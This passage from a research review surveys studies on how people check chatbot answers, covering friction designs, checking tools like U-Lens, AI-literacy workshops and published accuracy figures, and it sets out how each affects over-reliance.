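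*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six such obstacles in a study of 24 people doing short writing tasks. In one version, people had to draft their own response before the chatbot replied. In another, the chatbot's answer disappeared after 15 seconds until they unlocked it again. In a third, they had to hold down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard to read the answer.

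All six obstacles increased workload and time and made people feel the writing was more their own. The researchers did not measure whether people caught more mistakes. They concluded that extra effort helped when it went into the task but hindered people when it went into operating the interface.

### Making checks cheaper

People have good reason not to check everything. A check is worth making if its cost is less than

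chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, a check catches three-quarters of the mistakes, and acting on a mistake wastes 40 minutes. A check then saves three minutes on average, so it is worth making only if it takes less time than that. A tool can help by making checks quicker or by showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. This fits five earlier studies of 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

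*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do next. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence cues did. A test this small can't show how much it would help in general.

Such a ranking may be most useful on unfamiliar subjects. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 other people to mark doubtful passages in long answers, those who knew little about a subject often doubted the whole answer but couldn't say which claim to check. People who knew something about the subject could point to claims that conflicted with what they knew.

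People who check answers faster don't always judge them more accurately. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each of ten answers. When highlights linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question, the students decided about 15 seconds sooner, but they were also more likely to accept an answer, including a wrong one. They seem to have taken the highlights partly as a sign that the answer was authoritative.

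There is better evidence for ordinary links than for some special tools. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made people slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' claim-matching tool and Liao and Sundar's checking button both lowered trust, but neither experiment showed an improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Training

Reading about a chatbot's limits may not help people spot its mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some students in their last year of high school to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. According to a summary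 on the University of Warwick's website, the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

Practice may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot on six science problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

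| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The AUC for choosing between complete and incomplete prompts was 0.61 for pupils who attended the workshop and 0.56 for those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they treated the two kinds of prompt. Pupils who attended also got modestly better final scores.

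Clerc and colleagues also report that these pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their evidence is that the workshop group had a larger gap in accuracy between judging answers to complete prompts and judging answers to incomplete ones. The gap could also be larger because the workshop made pupils worse at judging the poor answers, so this result doesn't show that their judgement improved overall.

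The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The groups may have differed from the start. Still, the workshop exercises covered different subjects from the test, so the pupils may have carried over a habit of questioning answers. That habit could help even with subjects where they know nothing about the chatbot's accuracy.

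In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to. The study didn't assign knowledge or trust at random, so it can't show that teaching people about chatbots would help them find the right answer.

Training can also make people more cautious about asking particular kinds of question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. The animation and images encouraged people to think about which health questions to ask ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's intention to ask it higher-risk questions averaged 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12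 in the control group. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change.

People in the trial became more selective about when to use ChatGPT, although their trust in it also fell generally. But higher-risk questions are those where a mistake would do more harm, and ChatGPT isn't necessarily less accurate on them. The trial measured what people intended to ask and didn't test whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

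### Limiting unjustified transfer

Ibrahim and colleagues propose, but do not test, giving users plain summaries of how well a model performs, to help them correct their guesses about what else it can do. They point out that knowing a model scores 85% on MMLU is of little use to an everyday user.

People seem to want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% said this was important for health, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday information.

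Such summaries could help more when accuracy varies more between subjects. Carl had an AUC of 0.74 when he knew that his chatbot was right 90% of the time on history and 50% on tax law. If the figures were 90% and 80%, his AUC would be only 0.60. This would still compare well with many of the remedies above, and it would take him no extra time per question. But he would have to believe the figures and use them, and they would have to come from questions like his own.

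People may not make full use of published accuracy figures. In the three-task experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, people updated their estimates too slowly even with feedback on every item. They might learn faster from a published figure than from a series of single results, because they wouldn't have to keep count, but they might also find it less convincing than a mistake they had seen for themselves.

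A company could also give each kind of task its own interface, with one page for history and another for tax law. The three-task experiment used what looked like a single assistant, so it can't show whether separate interfaces would have reduced transfer. In the nearest test, by Dreyfuss and Raux, describing an AI as a "black box" instead of giving it a name and human features made people less likely to use it for everything.

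Separate interfaces might not stop trust from spreading, since Richardson and colleagues found that one algorithm's failure put people off unrelated ones. A page labelled "tax assistant" could also mislead people the way other specialist names do. If the same model answered on both pages, users who treated them as unrelated would also lose the transfer of trust that is justified.
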